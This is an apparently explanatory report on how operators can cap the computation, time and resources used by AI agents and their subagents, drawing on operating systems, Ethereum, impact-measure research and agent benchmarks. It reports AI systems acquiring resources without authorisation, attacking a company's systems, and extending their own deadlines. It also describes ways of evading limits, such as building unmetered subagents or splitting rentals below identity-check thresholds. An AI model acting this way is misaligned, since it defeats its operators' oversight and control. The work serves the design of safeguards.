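A lost connection also prevents agents from sharing a counter. If two groups of agents cannot communicate and one unit of the budget remains, neither can safely use it, because the other might do the same. Zhu and Wang show that disconnected groups can keep working only if each already has its own share of the budget. They prove that their method stays within budget under stated assumptions, including that agents can reach paid services only through the gateway. They tested the method with model checking and by deliberately crashing two programs,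 not on a working agent product.

### Older systems that count a whole family of programs

Per-agent limits have a weakness that appeared in operating systems long before AI agents. Linux can limit the processor time of a single process (a running program). When that process starts another, the new one inherits the limit but its count starts from zero, so ten child processes can together use ten times the limit.

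Linux control groups, introduced in 2008, solve this by counting processes together. A new process starts in its parent's group, and Linux adds up the processor time of everything in the group, including any smaller groups inside it. The operator can cap the group's memory, number of processes and rate of processor use. Control groups have no built-in cap on total processor time, so the operator's software has to read the running total and stop the group when it reaches the limit.

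Control groups also offer an alternative to dividing the budget in advance. The limits of the smaller groups can add up to more than the limit of the group that contains them, because Linux also counts their use toward the larger group's limit. An agent budget can work the same way if each call counts against the agent that made it and every agent above it. AISI's testing software does this when one limit on tokens or cost is nested inside another. This method leaves no share of the budget idle, but it depends more on good locks because every call has to update several counters.

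Ending a run has to stop the helpers as well as the first agent. One simple way is to kill the first agent's process group, the set of processes that the system treats as one job. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) enforces a time limit on image-analysis agents this way. But a process can leave its process group, often for a harmless reason such as running as a background service. A control group is harder to leave, as long as the agents lack permission to change it, and recent versions of Linux can kill every process in a control group with a single command.

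Killing local processes doesn't stop calls that a provider is already handling or jobs on other machines, so the gateway should refuse all further calls from the run, as TokenOps does until an operator allows the run to resume. If the software cuts off a call, it should keep the full advance charge, because the provider may bill for more than it had reported by then.

Ethereum, a blockchain that runs shared programs called contracts, limits computation with a unit called gas. Each operation uses an amount of gas that the network can work out before running it, and whoever starts a run sets its gas limit. When one contract calls another, it can pass on at most 63/64 of its remaining gas. A contract with 64,000 units left can pass on up to 63,000 and must keep at least 1,000. Any gas the second contract doesn't use returns to the first. If the second contract runs out, the network undoes its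 changes, and the first contract can use the gas it kept to handle the failure.

An agent tree needs a similar reserve, because the lead agent still has to combine the results after its subagents have used all the computation available to them. In other ways, Ethereum's task is easier. It knows how much gas each operation will use before running it, so a transaction can't exceed its limit. It also runs the operations in a transaction one at a time, so two of them can't update the counter of remaining gas at once. The software for an agent tree has to add both protections, by deducting computation from the remaining total before an agent uses it and by coordinating access to the counter.

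### Whether agent products count subagents

Ye and Tan compared eight widely used agent frameworks and found that all of them could cap rounds and elapsed time, but none enforced a conservation rule, which would keep the combined usage of subagents within the parent's budget. Since then, some products have added limits that cover subagents. Docker's run-wide budget covers them by default. Active Agents, another framework, can cap the number and total duration of all delegated calls, for example at six calls and 45 seconds, but the number of tokens those calls use can still vary widely.

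In other products, the developer has to link a subagent's count to its parent's. In the framework Pydantic AI, a subagent's tokens count toward the parent's limit only if the developer passes the parent's usage record to the subagent, as Pydantic's *multi agent applications* recommends. Guidance from the cloud provider AWS, *AGENTSUS01-BP05 Adopt specification-driven tasks for frontier agents and long-running workflows*, says that parents should pass their remaining budget to subagents, but calls this "an orchestration concern, not a platform feature." It suggests, among other things, putting the remaining budget in the subagent's instructions. Ye and Tan point out that models often exceed budgets, especially tight ones, that are only stated in their prompts, so something outside the model has to enforce the limit.

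A product can also report more than one total. In Anthropic's kit for building agents on Claude, the total cost and the breakdown by model include subagents, but the basic usage figure doesn't, so an operator who monitors only that figure would see only the first agent's work. The kit's spending cap may include subagents too, since the cost figure does, but an operator should confirm this with a cheap test run.

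The counter may also start over partway through a task. The same cap does not count spending from before a session was resumed, and Anthropic notes that clearing the conversation resets the budget. Docker's budget covers a whole session, but each new session gets a new budget. If a task can span several sessions, the operator needs a separate counter that continues from one session to the next and that agents cannot reset.

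Most of these products check their limits too late to prevent every overshoot. Docker checks between turns and advises users to leave some headroom. Pydantic says a request that crosses its spending limit still completes, and several runs can pass the check before any of them records its cost. These limits are adequate for controlling a bill, but an operator who needs a firm ceiling has to add a gateway that charges for each request before it runs.

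### Computation is not optimization

The limit is meant to restrict how hard the agents optimize, but even a perfect meter measures only the computation they use. A better model can do more with each token, as Wu and colleagues found when training raised a model's accuracy under the same budget. A budget that kept an older model from finding plans the operator hoped to rule out might therefore let a better model find them. A model can also draw on what it learned in training, and the computation used for that training doesn't count toward the run's limit.

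Agents can sometimes use far fewer tokens and still solve nearly as many problems. Ye and Tan had a pair of agents write and test code for 70 programming problems, once with a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and once with six rounds and no token limit. The tighter limits cut average use by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, but the success rate fell only from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the saving probably came from stopping a few runs that got stuck, because token use varied enormously when there was no token limit.

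Programs that agents write can widen the gap further. An agent might spend 1,000 tokens writing a program that tests a million plans. A token meter would count only those 1,000 tokens, even though the program did far more searching than the model.

A budget can limit optimization without measuring it exactly, as long as the model and its tools stay the same. Each attempt uses some minimum number of tokens. If that minimum is 50,000 and the budget is 10 million, the agent and its subagents together can make at most 200 attempts, however many subagents there are. If one attempt in a million is harmful, the earlier bound on picking the best of several tries means the risk of picking a harmful one is at most 0.02%. Agents that revise their best attempt can optimize harder than this, but the budget also limits how many revisions they can make.

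This reply requires the operator to set the budget for a particular model. A new model may need fewer tokens per attempt or produce harmful plans more often, and either change makes the old calculation wrong. The operator should measure both quantities again before keeping the same budget.

The operator can include the agents' programs in the measured total by running them in a control group with a limit on processor time. If a program can test 10,000 plans a second, a limit of 60 processor-seconds allows up to 600,000 tests. That is still a lot of searching, but the operator can calculate the maximum and lower the limit if necessary. Limiting computation on hardware that the operator cannot measure requires a limit on what the agents may acquire.

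The reply doesn't work when the model produces a harmful plan immediately, as in the paperclip example, because any budget large enough for useful work is also large enough for that plan.

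## Setting a limit on the resources an agent may acquire

A limit on computation covers only the computation that the operator measures. Suppose an agent tree may take 200 steps in total and uses ten of them to open an account with an outside AI service. If that service's agents then take 10,000 steps on the task, the operator's count is still ten. A limit on serial depth also misses the outside steps, because they are never numbered. A wall-clock limit stops the operator's machines on time, but a program on someone else's server keeps running.

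Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a way around computing limits in *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015). An AI told to achieve something within a certain number of computer cycles can comply by building a subagent that has the same goal but no limit on cycles. The AI only has to finish building the subagent before its own cycles run out. Armstrong added that a limit on energy has the same weakness.

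The other limits therefore depend on a limit on resource acquisition. An agent acquires resources when it gains the use of processors, accounts, money, services or people beyond those assigned to the task.

### What to fix, and over what period

The limit of *p* × *r* × *T* on what a run can compute applies only while the number of processors *p* stays fixed. An agent can raise *p* directly by renting a server, or indirectly by getting something it can use to obtain one, such as money, a password or a person's help. An operator has to limit all of these, and can cap both how much of each the run holds at once and how much it gains over the whole task. The table shows possible caps for a modest research task.

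| Resource | Most held at once | Most gained over the task |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 10 | 20 processor-hours |
| Agents | 5 running | 40 started |
| Credentials, such as passwords and access keys | 2 valid | 4 issued |
| Money | $20 available | $100 spent |
| Network access | 3 approved sites | 2 gigabytes transferred |
| Paid services | 1 subscription | 500 requests |
| People | 1 person helping | 3 hours of their work |

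Neither kind of cap can replace the other. An agent capped at ten processors at a time can still use 240 processor-hours in a day. If the operator caps only the total, at 24 processor-hours, the agent can use 1,440 processors for one minute and finish before anyone has looked at its work.

An agent may earn money as well as spend it, so a cap on total spending over the task should count everything the agent spends and ignore what it earns. If the agent buys $80 of computing and sells the results for $80, its balance hasn't changed, but it has used $80 of computing.

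Credentials are different again, because they can be used repeatedly. One administrator's key may allow its holder to create a hundred new accounts, so the operator should check what each key gives access to, as well as how many keys there are. Keys can also remain valid after the task ends, so the operator can issue keys that expire within an hour and cancel all of them when the run ends.

The list includes people because they have their own processors, money and credentials. An agent that is allowed to email anyone can ask a stranger to run a program, and the operator's meters will not record the work.

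### When a service or a leftover program counts as the agent's own

Every useful agent relies on some computation that it has not acquired. A web search uses many of the search company's processors, but it would be odd to say that the agent had acquired them. Renting the same processors for an hour is clearly acquisition. Translation services, websites that run code for their users, and other companies' AI agents fall between these two cases.

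An operator could count only the resources the agent controls toward the limit, but that leaves out a program that the agent started and can no longer stop. Counting only the resources bought for the run leaves out free trials and borrowed accounts. Counting every resource whose use the agent causes covers those cases but also includes far too much, such as a hundred servers that someone rents to follow up an idea in the agent's report.

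Armstrong doubted that anyone could find a definition without gaps. In *Tackling the subagent problem*, he argued that an imperfect definition of a subagent encourages an agent to build one that falls slightly outside it. In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, he called identifying subagents in general an unsolved problem and suspected that it is unsolvable. He was replying to a proposal that tried to avoid needing a definition by comparing the world with its state before any subagent existed and penalizing the agent for the difference. Armstrong objected that the agent's penalty with a subagent has to be larger than its penalty without one, and that a subagent can make fine adjustments to keep the agent's penalty small.

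Armstrong had in mind a very capable agent that searches for gaps in the definition. An operator today has an easier problem, because a run reaches the outside world through a limited number of channels, and the operator can make a rule for each. The operator can put narrow services, such as a weather forecast or a dictionary, on an approved list, cap the requests to them, and accept whatever computation they do. Anything that does general-purpose work, such as a rented server, another AI model or a site that runs submitted code, should count as part of the agent tree, and the agent shouldn't have access to it if the operator can't meter it.

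The same approach works for programs the agent leaves running. If someone asks an agent to set up a nightly backup, for example, the backup program has to continue after the agent's run ends. The operator can treat every such program as the agent's own and stop it when the run ends, unless a person has taken responsibility for it and given it a separate limit.

These rules still require judgment about what a service can do. Many ordinary products, including spreadsheets, can run small programs, so an agent may get computation from a service that an operator approved for another purpose.

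### A penalty on power that misses a subagent

Another approach is to build the limit into the agent's goal by subtracting a penalty when the agent gains power. One well-known penalty, attainable utility preservation, treats power as the ability to achieve many different goals. It measures how much the agent's actions change its ability to achieve goals other than its own. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong used a small example to show how such a penalty can miss power that the agent gives to something else.

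A robot moves on a grid of squares. It gets a reward of γⁿ if it or another robot reaches a blue button in *n* turns, where γ is a number slightly below 1. A red button stands for something the designers don't want the robot to be able to do. From *d* squares away, the robot could reach the red button in *d* turns, so its power over that button is γᵈ. The robot gets a penalty whenever this power is greater than it was at the start.

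The robot starts eight squares from the red button. If γ is 0.95, its power at the start is 0.95⁸, or 0.66. A short corridor to the blue button leads right past the red one. One square from the red button, the robot's power would be 0.95, and it would incur a penalty of 0.29 for that turn. If the designers give the penalty enough weight, the robot instead takes a long corridor and reaches the blue button in 28 turns, for a reward of 0.24. The penalty seems to have worked.

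But the parts for a second robot are nearby, and that robot could walk down the short corridor in nine turns. If the first robot needs five turns to build it, the second robot presses the blue button after 14 turns, for a reward of 0.49. The penalty is zero throughout, because it measures only what the first robot could do, and the first robot is still eight squares from the red button. Building the second robot is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than 19 turns.

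This works only if the first robot gives up control of the second. If the second robot obeyed orders, the first could tell it to step onto the red button as it walked past. The first robot's power would then be 0.95, and the penalty would apply. So the penalty gives the agent a reason to build a subagent that nobody controls, which is worse than having no penalty. The example also shows why control is a poor test of which resources belong to an agent.

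The second robot may go anywhere near the red button but must not press it. If it were going to press the button, the first robot could get the button pressed just by waiting, which would raise the first robot's measured power. This restriction disappears in another version of the penalty, which compares each action with doing nothing for one turn. The first robot does nothing forever after building the second, so its penalty is zero from then on, whatever the second robot does.

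Armstrong traced the problem to how the penalty depends on the agent's own possible future actions. An agent can lower its measured power by restricting those actions, with or without a subagent. A robot that disabled its own ability to turn could walk straight past the red button without penalty, because it could no longer reach the button.

His construction is harder to carry out when the penalty covers many goals at once, because the subagent has to keep the first agent's power steady for all of them. He thought a capable agent could still manage it, and pointed out that the agent only needs to reduce the penalty, not remove it.

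The replies disagreed about how to fix this. One reader thought the problem was that the penalty treats people and subagents alike. When a boy breaks a vase, the reader argued, whether he or his parents are responsible depends on his age and much else, so a robust measure would need a lot of specific knowledge about the world. Another reader thought responsibility was a distraction and expected a simple measure to be enough. A later version of the penalty measures the agent's power to achieve its own goal, so that any help from a subagent towards that goal raises the penalty. Armstrong found a gap in this version too, because it still compares each action with doing nothing.

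In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) includes a version of this penalty in a broader design and claims guarantees for agents that start other agents, even when the agent has learned its goals with small errors. The design scores five goals separately and weights them so that deference to people ranks first and the task last. Operators of commercial models can't install goals like these, so for most operators the result is a research direction.

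Armstrong's analysis suggests how to design an ordinary resource meter. Some older penalties measure changes in the world, no matter who makes them. If such a penalty compares the world with one in which the agent never acted, creating a subagent does not help the agent evade it. An operator can likewise measure all the processors in use on an account or network, instead of only those that a particular agent controls.

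### Whether an agent would want to be copied

Copies are the easiest subagents to make. An agent that cares about its own future rewards may or may not want to copy itself, depending on whether it counts the copy's rewards as its own. Orseau (2014) formalized this question in *The Multi-Slot Framework*, where agents occupy slots, roughly robot bodies or computers. At each step, every agent acts, the environment copies agents to other slots or deletes them, and then each remaining agent receives an observation and a reward.

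Orseau compared copy-centered agents, which value the futures of all their direct copies equally, with slot-centered agents, which value only what happens in one slot. Both kinds of agent know how their environment works.

Suppose an agent can either stay where it is for a reward of *R*′ or move to another slot for a reward of *R*. The copy-centered agent moves whenever *R* is greater than *R*′. The slot-centered agent never moves, because it gives no weight to rewards in other slots.

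In a second experiment, the environment copies the agent to the new slot, where the copy receives *R*. The original stays behind, receives nothing, and is deleted one step later. The copy-centered agent gives each of the two a weight of one half. If it accepts at every step, its total value *V* satisfies

*V* = ½(*R* + γ*V*) + ½ × 0

which gives *V* = *R*/(2 − γ). Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Always staying is worth *R*′/(1 − γ). The agent accepts only if *R* is greater than *R*′ × (2 − γ)/(1 − γ). With a γ of 0.9, the reward for being copied has to be 11 times the reward for staying.

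Learning agents behave differently. AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns about any computable environment, accepts whenever *R* is greater than *R*′. It never expects to be the copy that gets deleted, because no agent has ever observed its own deletion. A slot-centered learner that knows it is in this type of environment, but not which slot it occupies, repeats its past behavior. It refuses if it has never been copied, and keeps accepting if its designers have forced it to accept often enough. A companion paper, *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, gives the formal results.

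An operator therefore can't assume that a reward-seeking agent will want copies of itself or that it will avoid them. Its training may decide which, and the habit-driven agent suggests that an agent trained to delegate constantly may keep doing so. The main reason to expect copying is that copies can help with the task, but Orseau's model leaves this out because its agents cannot interact. An agent that wants its task done has a reason to start copies even if it doesn't care what happens to them, just as it has a reason to rent a server.

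### An agent that gains nothing from the outside world

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, tried to remove that reason. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave.

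BoMAI tries to maximize only its reward for the current episode. While the door is closed, it can't affect anything outside the room. By the time the door opens, it has received all the reward it can get for that episode. Money, processors or helpers outside would therefore not increase that reward, even if it could work out how to get them. By contrast, an agent limited only by a stopping time could use extra helpers before its deadline.

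The argument assumes that no information leaves the room before the door opens and that the agent cares about nothing beyond the episode. It also assumes that the true environment is among those the agent considers possible. Cohen and colleagues guarantee this by having the agent consider an enormous set, such as every environment a computer could simulate.

Even then, BoMAI could come to believe, falsely, that its reward depends on events outside the room, if that belief fitted everything it had seen so far. To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make the agent favor models of the world that need little memory. They assume that a model with this mistake needs more memory than the true one to predict equally well. From this they prove that BoMAI very probably ends up with a model in which outside events have no effect on its reward. The guarantee holds only eventually, so BoMAI could still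 be ambitious in early episodes.

BoMAI also needs help from a person while it learns. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses its actions, with a probability *p* proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn if the mentor takes over. Because BoMAI learns from the mentor only when that happens, the expected gain in information from each episode is at least proportional to *p*². BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so the sum of *p*² over all episodes has to be finite, and *p* shrinks towards zero. BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

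Cohen and colleagues say that the algorithm is far from practical, since it would have to simulate the whole world many times over. The agent can also still try to influence the operator, who types in its rewards. But parts of the arrangement are easy to copy. An operator can run an agent without a network connection, score its work, and only then let the work have any effect outside. This suits tasks such as proving a theorem or repairing a program from a local copy, but not tasks that require searching the web or dealing with customers.

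### Whether agents can and do acquire resources

AISI built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families, to test whether agents could copy themselves and keep the copies running without human help. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides this ability into obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing the model on new computers, and remaining on them.

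The strongest of the five models Black and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. This standard is generous, since an agent that succeeds on 7% of independent tries would meet it. The models could rent computers from cloud providers, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not pose a credible threat of replicating themselves but were improving quickly.

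AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reported that success rates on the institute's self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, though AISI thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. Both sets of results predate today's strongest models, so an operator should treat them as a minimum estimate of what those models can do.

An agent can acquire resources without being asked to. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes an incident during the training of ROME, an agent model from a team at the Chinese company Alibaba. The model used some of the processors on the training servers to mine cryptocurrency, which was neither requested nor needed for its tasks. The developers first noticed a problem when the cloud provider's firewall reported suspicious network traffic. They suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder until they compared the alert times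 with the training records and found that the traffic coincided with the agent's use of its tools.

The developers already owned these processors, but nobody had assigned them to the agent's task. A limit on renting new ones would not have stopped the agent from using them. An operator needs to record which processors each run may use, even within a single data center.

A much larger incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's August 2026 report, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

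The agents on the board were working together but did not all descend from one first agent, so a separate counter for each agent tree would not have captured their combined work. The cap on agents should therefore include any agent that a run can exchange messages with, and an operator who finds two runs in contact should count both on a single counter.

The two incidents show that agents have acquired resources in ordinary training and testing, but they are too few to show how often this happens. METR's explanation suggests that agents may do it to score well on a task rather than to gain power for its own sake.

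### Monitoring from outside the agent

An agent's own account of what it holds may be incomplete or false, so the operator needs records from elsewhere. Software outside the agent can check each action against a list of permissions before the action happens. This is the only kind of monitoring described here that can prevent an acquisition instead of reporting it, at least when the software refuses any action not on the list. However, it checks actions one at a time, and a permitted action can have effects that whoever wrote the list did not anticipate. If a person can grant exceptions, the agent may also persuade that person to grant one, so it helps if that person isn't waiting for the agent's results.

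Spending records show what the run has bought but omit everything free, including trial accounts, donated computing and processors that the operator already owns, as in the ROME case. Some bills also arrive hours after the computing, so a run could end before the record shows a problem.

Network records cover free services as well as paid ones, and ROME's developers found the mining through them. They show which machines the run contacted and how much data it sent, but not what those machines did next. A message of a few hundred characters can start a job that runs for a week. Traffic to an approved provider looks the same whether the agent is using one approved service or several others from the same company. Network records are most useful when the list of permitted destinations is short, because unusual traffic then stands out.

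Agent identifiers, such as the label that TokenOps attaches to every call, help connect records from different places. If the operator's gateway also signs each label, an outside service can recognize that ten apparent customers belong to the same run and report their combined use to the operator. But it is not obvious what such a label should identify. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that AI agents have no bodies, can copy, split and merge, and are often already ensembles of several instances running on different models. The paper is about legal responsibility when an agent causes harm, but anyone who keeps a budget for an agent must also decide what counts as one agent.

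The forum post *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* describes two AI systems debating in front of a third that judges them. All three may come from the same trained weights, which makes them the same AI in one sense. The debaters also have similar instructions, so they resemble each other more than they resemble the judge. But training rewards each of the three for something different.

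For a resource limit, the label should identify the run whose budget the agent draws on. Two copies with identical weights need different labels if they work for different customers, and a large model and a small one need the same label if they belong to the same agent tree. When an agent splits, both parts simply keep its label. The limit still misses any agent that operates without a label, and labels are of little use with services that don't ask for them.

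Cloud providers can check who their customers are before renting out processors, as banks do before opening an account. The models that AISI tested in 2025 had difficulty passing such checks, so the checks are a real obstacle for an agent acting alone. They are much less effective when the agent uses an account that has already passed, especially the operator's own. If several providers check only customers who rent more than a certain amount, an agent tree could also avoid the checks by renting less than that from each of them, and no provider would see the total. A person who rents a server on the agent's behalf would pass the check without having to give false information.

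An operator can close part of this gap by asking the provider to set a firm quota on the account and to send an alert whenever someone creates a new key or starts a new machine. The quota holds even if the operator's software fails, because the provider enforces it. It covers only that provider's machines, so the operator still has to restrict which other machines the run can reach.

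## Choosing between the limits and testing that they hold

Suppose an agent writes 50 tokens a second and has two hours for a task. Alone, it can write 360,000 tokens, while forty copies working in parallel can write 14.4 million. The table shows what happens when the operator adds another limit to the two-hour deadline, assuming every copy writes without a break.

| Limit added to the deadline | One agent can write | 40 copies can write | 40 copies stop after |
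|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360,000 tokens | 14.4 million tokens | 2 hours |
| 360,000 tokens for each agent | 360,000 | 14.4 million | 2 hours |
| 360,000 tokens on the longest chain | 360,000 | 14.4 million | 2 hours |
| Four agents running at once | 360,000 | 1.44 million | 2 hours |
| 1 million tokens for the whole tree | 360,000 | 1 million | 500 seconds |
| 1 million tokens for the whole tree, four agents at once | 360,000 | 1 million | 83 minutes |

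The cap of 1 million tokens never affects an agent working alone, but it removes 93% of what 40 copies could write. The cap of 360,000 tokens on the longest chain has no effect because no chain can get any longer in two hours, but it would matter if the provider ran the model faster. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), which tests how well agents manage their own running time, measured about 80 tokens a second for Claude Fable 5.1. At that speed, one agent could write 576,000 tokens in two hours, and the 360,000-token cap would stop it after 75 minutes.

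The effect of a tighter serial limit depends on how the software counts tokens. With a limit of 100,000 tokens, each copy has to stop after 2,000 seconds. If the count then starts from zero for fresh copies that use none of the earlier results, the tree can still write 14.4 million tokens. The cautious count treats new work as depending on everything that has already finished, so the tree has to stop at 4 million.

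A limit on resource acquisition doesn't change any of these figures, but they are correct only if that limit is in place. Without it, a copy could run more agents on machines that the operator's counter doesn't cover.

### What each limit bounds and what it costs

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open | What to monitor | Who can monitor it | Useful work it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
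| Wall-clock limit | How long the operator's machines work on the task | The number of copies, and programs on other machines | Start and end times | The operator alone | Long builds and experiments |
| Per-agent limit | The steps of any one agent | The number of agents, side by side or in relay | Each agent's step count | The operator's agent software | Long tasks that suit a single agent |
| Limit on serial depth | How far one result can build on another | The number of parallel attempts | Which results each step used | The operator, if every call passes through one gateway | Debugging, negotiation and repeated revision |
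| Tree-wide limit on total computation | Breadth and depth together | Speed, and machines without a meter | Every model call and every program's processor time | The operator, with the provider's records as a check | Wide searches and long tasks |
| Cap on agents running at once | How fast the tree can work | The total over a long run | The number of running agents | The operator | Quick results from wide searches |
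| Limit on resource acquisition | What the run can add to its assigned resources | How the agents use what they already have | Spending, credentials, machines and network traffic | The operator together with cloud and payment providers | Tasks that need new accounts or the open web |

Tighter limits prevent more useful work. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model on repairing short programs, with and without a cap of 1,532 tokens, about enough for two attempts. The cap lowered the share of successful runs from 73.5% to 53.5%, but it also cut the tokens used per success from 13,720 to 1,179. On another set of programs, the model succeeded in 63% of runs with a cap that allowed one attempt, 71% with two and 82% with four.

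On some tasks, a shorter limit barely lowers performance. In AgentTime, the longest working time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest. GPT-6 Astra worked about 12 times longer on the longest request, but its score improved on only 23% of tasks and stayed the same on 64%. But on the engineering tasks in OWE-Bench, scores rose every time the limit doubled. An operator therefore has to measure how much a shorter limit lowers performance on the kind of work the agents will do.

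### Limits that cover each other's gaps

A tree-wide limit on total computation works best with a limit on resource acquisition, which keeps the work on machines where computation is metered. But an agent that is only waiting uses hardly any tokens, so a run with a budget of a million tokens could keep its passwords and background programs for months without reaching either limit. A wall-clock limit ends such a run. These three limits are a reasonable minimum for an agent that can start subagents. If people need time to react, a cap on the number of agents running at once can be added to slow the tree down.

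A time limit that can pause needs a second limit that keeps running, so that pauses can't extend a run indefinitely. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), a test in which agents build climate models, gives each run six hours of working time and stops the clock during certain failures at the model provider. It allows at most six hours of pauses and caps the whole run at 18 hours of real time.

Other combinations of limits add less protection than they seem to. A run with a deadline, a cap on each agent's steps and a cap on serial depth can still use any number of copies. Replacing the per-agent cap with a cap on the number of agents running at once fixes this if the software uses the cautious count.

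### Matching the limit to the worry

An operator may worry most that the agents will act faster than people can respond. Forty copies at 50 tokens a second write about 90,000 words a minute, the length of a novel. A cap on total tokens doesn't give anyone time to intervene, because the copies may use it all within eight minutes. A cap of four agents at once cuts the output tenfold, but it is still too fast to read. Releasing the budget in parts is safer. If the software pauses the tree after every 100,000 tokens until a person approves the next part, 40 copies work for 50 seconds at a time, and each pause lasts as long as the person needs. The run takes longer, and the approvals are worth little if the person approves without looking at the work.

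A limit on total computation, including the processor time of programs the agents write, is preferable for controlling breadth of search. The operator can also cap how many candidate solutions the tree of agents may submit for scoring. This limits how strongly solutions can be selected by score, provided the agents can't calculate the score another way.

Preventing long hidden planning requires a limit on serial depth and a model that reasons in readable text. If agents can save notes, the count of serial steps has to continue across sessions, because otherwise a plan can grow a little in each one. A cap on total tokens limits the length of any chain only loosely, since one agent could use all the tokens on a single chain.

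Limiting resource acquisition matters most if the concern is effects that outlast the task, because a deadline doesn't stop programs the agent has started on other people's machines. None of these limits can undo a sent email or a payment, so such actions need approval beforehand.

### How agents treat a limit in their instructions

Telling agents the limit takes less work than enforcing it, so an operator may rely on instructions alone. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three models to work on each of 222 tasks for a stated time, ranging from one minute to 60 hours. They counted a run as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested time.

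| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Early | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Late | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Typical error, as a factor of the request | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Increase in running time when the request was 16 times longer | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

Fable mostly ran for as long as it estimated the task needed. It overran 79% of the shortest time requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. Astra's late runs were usually only slightly late, taking a median of 1.15 times the requested time. Each model ran in its own developer's agent software, but most of the difference between Fable and Astra remained when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the software on 34 of the tasks.

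A language model has no internal clock and may go a long time without checking an outside one. When told to work on a chemistry question for 75 seconds, Fable reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the time, and answered after 15 minutes. The instruction was to work for the full period, not to stop before a deadline, so a late finish is weaker evidence of disobedience than it would be if overrunning were banned. Still, a timer outside the agents had to end 41 runs that reached twice the longest time requested for that task.

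An agent that ends on time may not have worked the whole time. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs with records clear enough to classify, the agent seemed to have finished and then explicitly waited for the time to pass. In another 74, it spent the end of the run rechecking earlier work, which may have been useful. An operator who wants to know how much optimization an agent did in two hours needs a record of the work as well as the time.

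Stated token budgets have had even less effect. When Nabi and colleagues told their model that it had 1,532 tokens but did not enforce that limit, its runs averaged 9,281 tokens, compared with 10,088 when the instructions mentioned no budget. Of the 544 runs with the stated budget, 121 continued to a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens.

Telling the model about an enforced cap did not help it use the cap well either. It succeeded in 57.9% of runs when its instructions stated the cap, 60.7% when they contained an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead, and 53.5% when they contained neither. The difference between the first two rates could be due to chance. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, the experiment would have suggested that stating the cap helps. Nabi and colleagues tested only small open models on short tasks, so stronger models may respond differently.

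Training can improve compliance. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), agents trained to work within stated budgets of steps, tokens and calls to outside services did better than untrained ones, even on budgets absent from their training. None of the training methods produced perfect compliance across all budgets. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *BAGEN* that leading models overestimated their chances of finishing within their remaining budgets and kept working on tasks that were likely to fail. Stopping early cut token use in failed attempts by 28% to 64%.

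### Budgets that agents leave unspent

Agents can also use much less than their limits allow. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports two case studies in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and more for computing. It could start subagents and check its remaining time and money at any moment, and its instructions encouraged it to use what was left.

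One agent used just over a third of its budget for model calls and the other about 40%. The first had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both kept revising papers that their own reviewing tools had rejected. The researchers who wrote the original papers also rejected them. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents didn't understand how much they could do in an hour.

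By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol, working on one of the two questions with the same budget, spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Only a few hundred dollars of that went to writing the paper, because little else remained by then. An operator who had watched only the Opus runs might have concluded that the $3,000 cap would never matter. Three runs are too few to show what is typical of either model, but they show that one model's unused budget is a poor guide to what another will spend.

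### Agents that change their own deadlines

An agent's cooperation matters even more if the agent can edit the limit. In the best-known case, from 2024, Sakana AI's AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine learning research, tried to extend its own time limit when its experiments ran too long, instead of making them faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behavior by AI systems, includes this case. Two of the AI Scientist's creators co-wrote the paper.

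More recent agents have extended their deadlines by mistake. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports five runs in which agents chose and investigated their own research questions. In three of them, the software shortened the agent's conversation to save space, and the agent then mistook an old message about resuming work for a new one and gave itself up to 260 extra seconds. One agent noticed the mistake and withdrew the extension. The experimenters took all times from separate records, so the mistakes did not affect their measurements.

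Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also cite a September 2026 investigation by Sydney Von Arx and others into agents that apparently came from OpenAI's internal runs. According to the investigation, the agents used an outside service to find out when their runs would end. In AgentTime itself, the timer ran outside the agents' working environment. The agents could look at a clock but could not see or change the official time.

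### Testing what a limit counts

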